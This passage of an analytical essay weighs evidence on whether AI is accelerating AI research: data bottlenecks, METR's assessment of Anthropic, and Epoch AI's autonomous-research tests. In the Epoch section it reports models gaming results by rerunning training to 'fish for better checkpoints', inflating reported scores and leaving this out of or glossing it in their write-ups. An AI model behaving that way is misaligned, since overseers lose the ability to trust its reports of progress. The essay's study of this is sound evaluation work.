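Reed also expects the process to take several attempts. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round would probably fail and researchers would need time to learn how to use the data. He thinks such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments, considers recordings of experts at work too unstructured for current methods. His view is compatible with Forethought's plan, which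 relies on a learning method that doesn't exist yet.

Companies may also refuse to take part, since their data often protects them from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer more than the data could ever earn its owner, perhaps partly in shares. AI companies could also train a separate model on a company's records and promise to use it nowhere else. That would preserve the owner's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than from data pooled across many firms.

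A deal that would benefit everyone might still fail. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary sandwich industry in which Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. AI trained on all three companies' data would raise the industry's profit from $3 to $9, and AI trained on the data of only two would raise it to $5. In the second case, the remaining company would own the only scarce input and could take $4 of the $5.

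| Companies that sell their data | Industry profit | What a company that holds out gets | What the sellers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | $1 each | – |
| Two | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| All three | $9 | – | $9 |

No two companies would sell without the third, because their combined total would fall from $2 to $1. If all three agreed to sell, at least one would get no more than $3 and would do better to back out and take $4. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would remove the temptation to back out, because a company that refused would go back to $1. Forethought is unsure how realistic the example is. Real industries have more firms, which makes unanimous agreement harder, but any one firm's records are more likely to be replaceable.

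Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because a company that adopts AI puts pressure on its rivals to follow. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. The two essays disagree less here than their conclusions suggest. Both predict that AI will need data from real workplaces, and they differ mainly over how much it would need and how long collecting it would take.

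### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best public evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 staff, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

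That conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

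METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips for experiments. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to

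labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grew tenfold, the extra labour would multiply progress by 3.5 and the extra compute by 2.8. A software intelligence explosion would miss most of the gain from compute, because the stock of chips would hardly grow.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Testing ideas also takes compute, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten to allow for ideas becoming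 harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

A similar rough calculation by Forethought also gives ten times the research labour and about twice the overall pace, at the point where AI systems alone would match human researchers alone. Together, the two calculations imply that Anthropic is already close to the start of a software intelligence explosion, but tests of whether AI can do research independently suggest otherwise. The pace of progress may therefore double well before AI can replace human researchers.

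METR's finding is fairly strong evidence that a shortage of data is not yet preventing AI from speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Comparing two periods can't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising, and human experts are still supplying ideas and judgement. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because researchers are using up the easier ideas faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't see its findings about data.

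Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found, on three of four measures, an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. It began during METR's earlier period, so it probably doesn't explain the later doubling. But it happened without AI doing much of the research, which shows that one new method can raise the pace for a time without any feedback loop.

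The finding is weak evidence against Reed's view, because he expects AI to improve quickly at tasks with clear answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives him some support. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used. The result fits Reed's warning that benchmark scores can exaggerate ability. However, a model can fall short of a professional standard and still be approaching it quickly.

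### Tests of independent research

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI can invent a training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, with no internet access, to improve on a strong existing method of post-training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of self-distillation, the technique from the previous section that uses feedback such as error messages. Self-distillation had been published too recently for either model to have seen it.

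On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only legitimate improvements. The model seems to have achieved even that gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Claude Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

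Newer models that had probably seen the self-distillation paper in training also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. A model given the text of the paper still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

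Forethought's paradigm tax would predict this, because a model can read one paper about a new method and still be unable to use it well. But the test covered one technique and did not vary the amount of material about it, so the models may instead have been poor at running a long project. Epoch AI could separate the two explanations by asking models to rebuild an equally complicated older method that thousands of tutorials explain. If they succeeded at that but failed at self-distillation, a lack of examples would be the likely cause.

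The inflated results also support part of Reed's argument. The models raised the number they reported without improving the method, and people had to examine the work to discover this. A company that let AI systems judge their own progress could mistake inflated results for real progress on a much larger scale. In this case, though, careful checking inside a digital environment was enough to catch the problem, without customers or markets.

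*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached a similar result using a different method. Agents worked for six days on the main research questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that more targeted training might overcome their lack of creativity and judgement, but warns that other limits could then appear, including the need to collect data from real-world experiments.

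These results are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. If people choose the questions and AI does most of the engineering, research can go much faster even though AI can't yet do it alone. The findings support Forethought's expectation that automated research can speed up despite gaps in the data, and Reed's expectation that it will do so unevenly. They don't test either side's main prediction, because no AI system has yet gone well beyond human methods or tried to learn the other jobs in the economy from inside a data centre.

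### Evidence that would settle the dispute

To tell whether progress was accelerating, outsiders would need data on at least three successive periods, including the research compute used in each. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI does and how it divides its compute. With those figures, economists could estimate how long each equal gain in capability would have taken on a fixed number of chips. For Forethought's view to be right, those times would have to keep falling.

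Repeating a version of Epoch AI's test each year could measure the data handicap directly. Researchers would give the latest models a short write-up of a method that AI had recently invented, and record how much extra time and compute the models needed to use it as well as a familiar one. If this overhead stayed at about 50%, the loss of human data would slow progress without stopping the acceleration. If it grew faster than research was speeding up, progress would stop accelerating.

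Reed's prediction needs a test outside AI research. A company could choose several jobs for which it had no workplace data and have real clients judge its models' work, but not train the models on those verdicts. After a year of automated research, it would have new clients judge the new models' work in the same way. Much better verdicts would count heavily against Reed, while large gains on benchmarks alone would support him. The company could then give the new models a month of recordings from each job and compare them with human apprentices who had spent that month there. If the models learned as much as the apprentices, the remaining obstacle would be getting permission to record the work.
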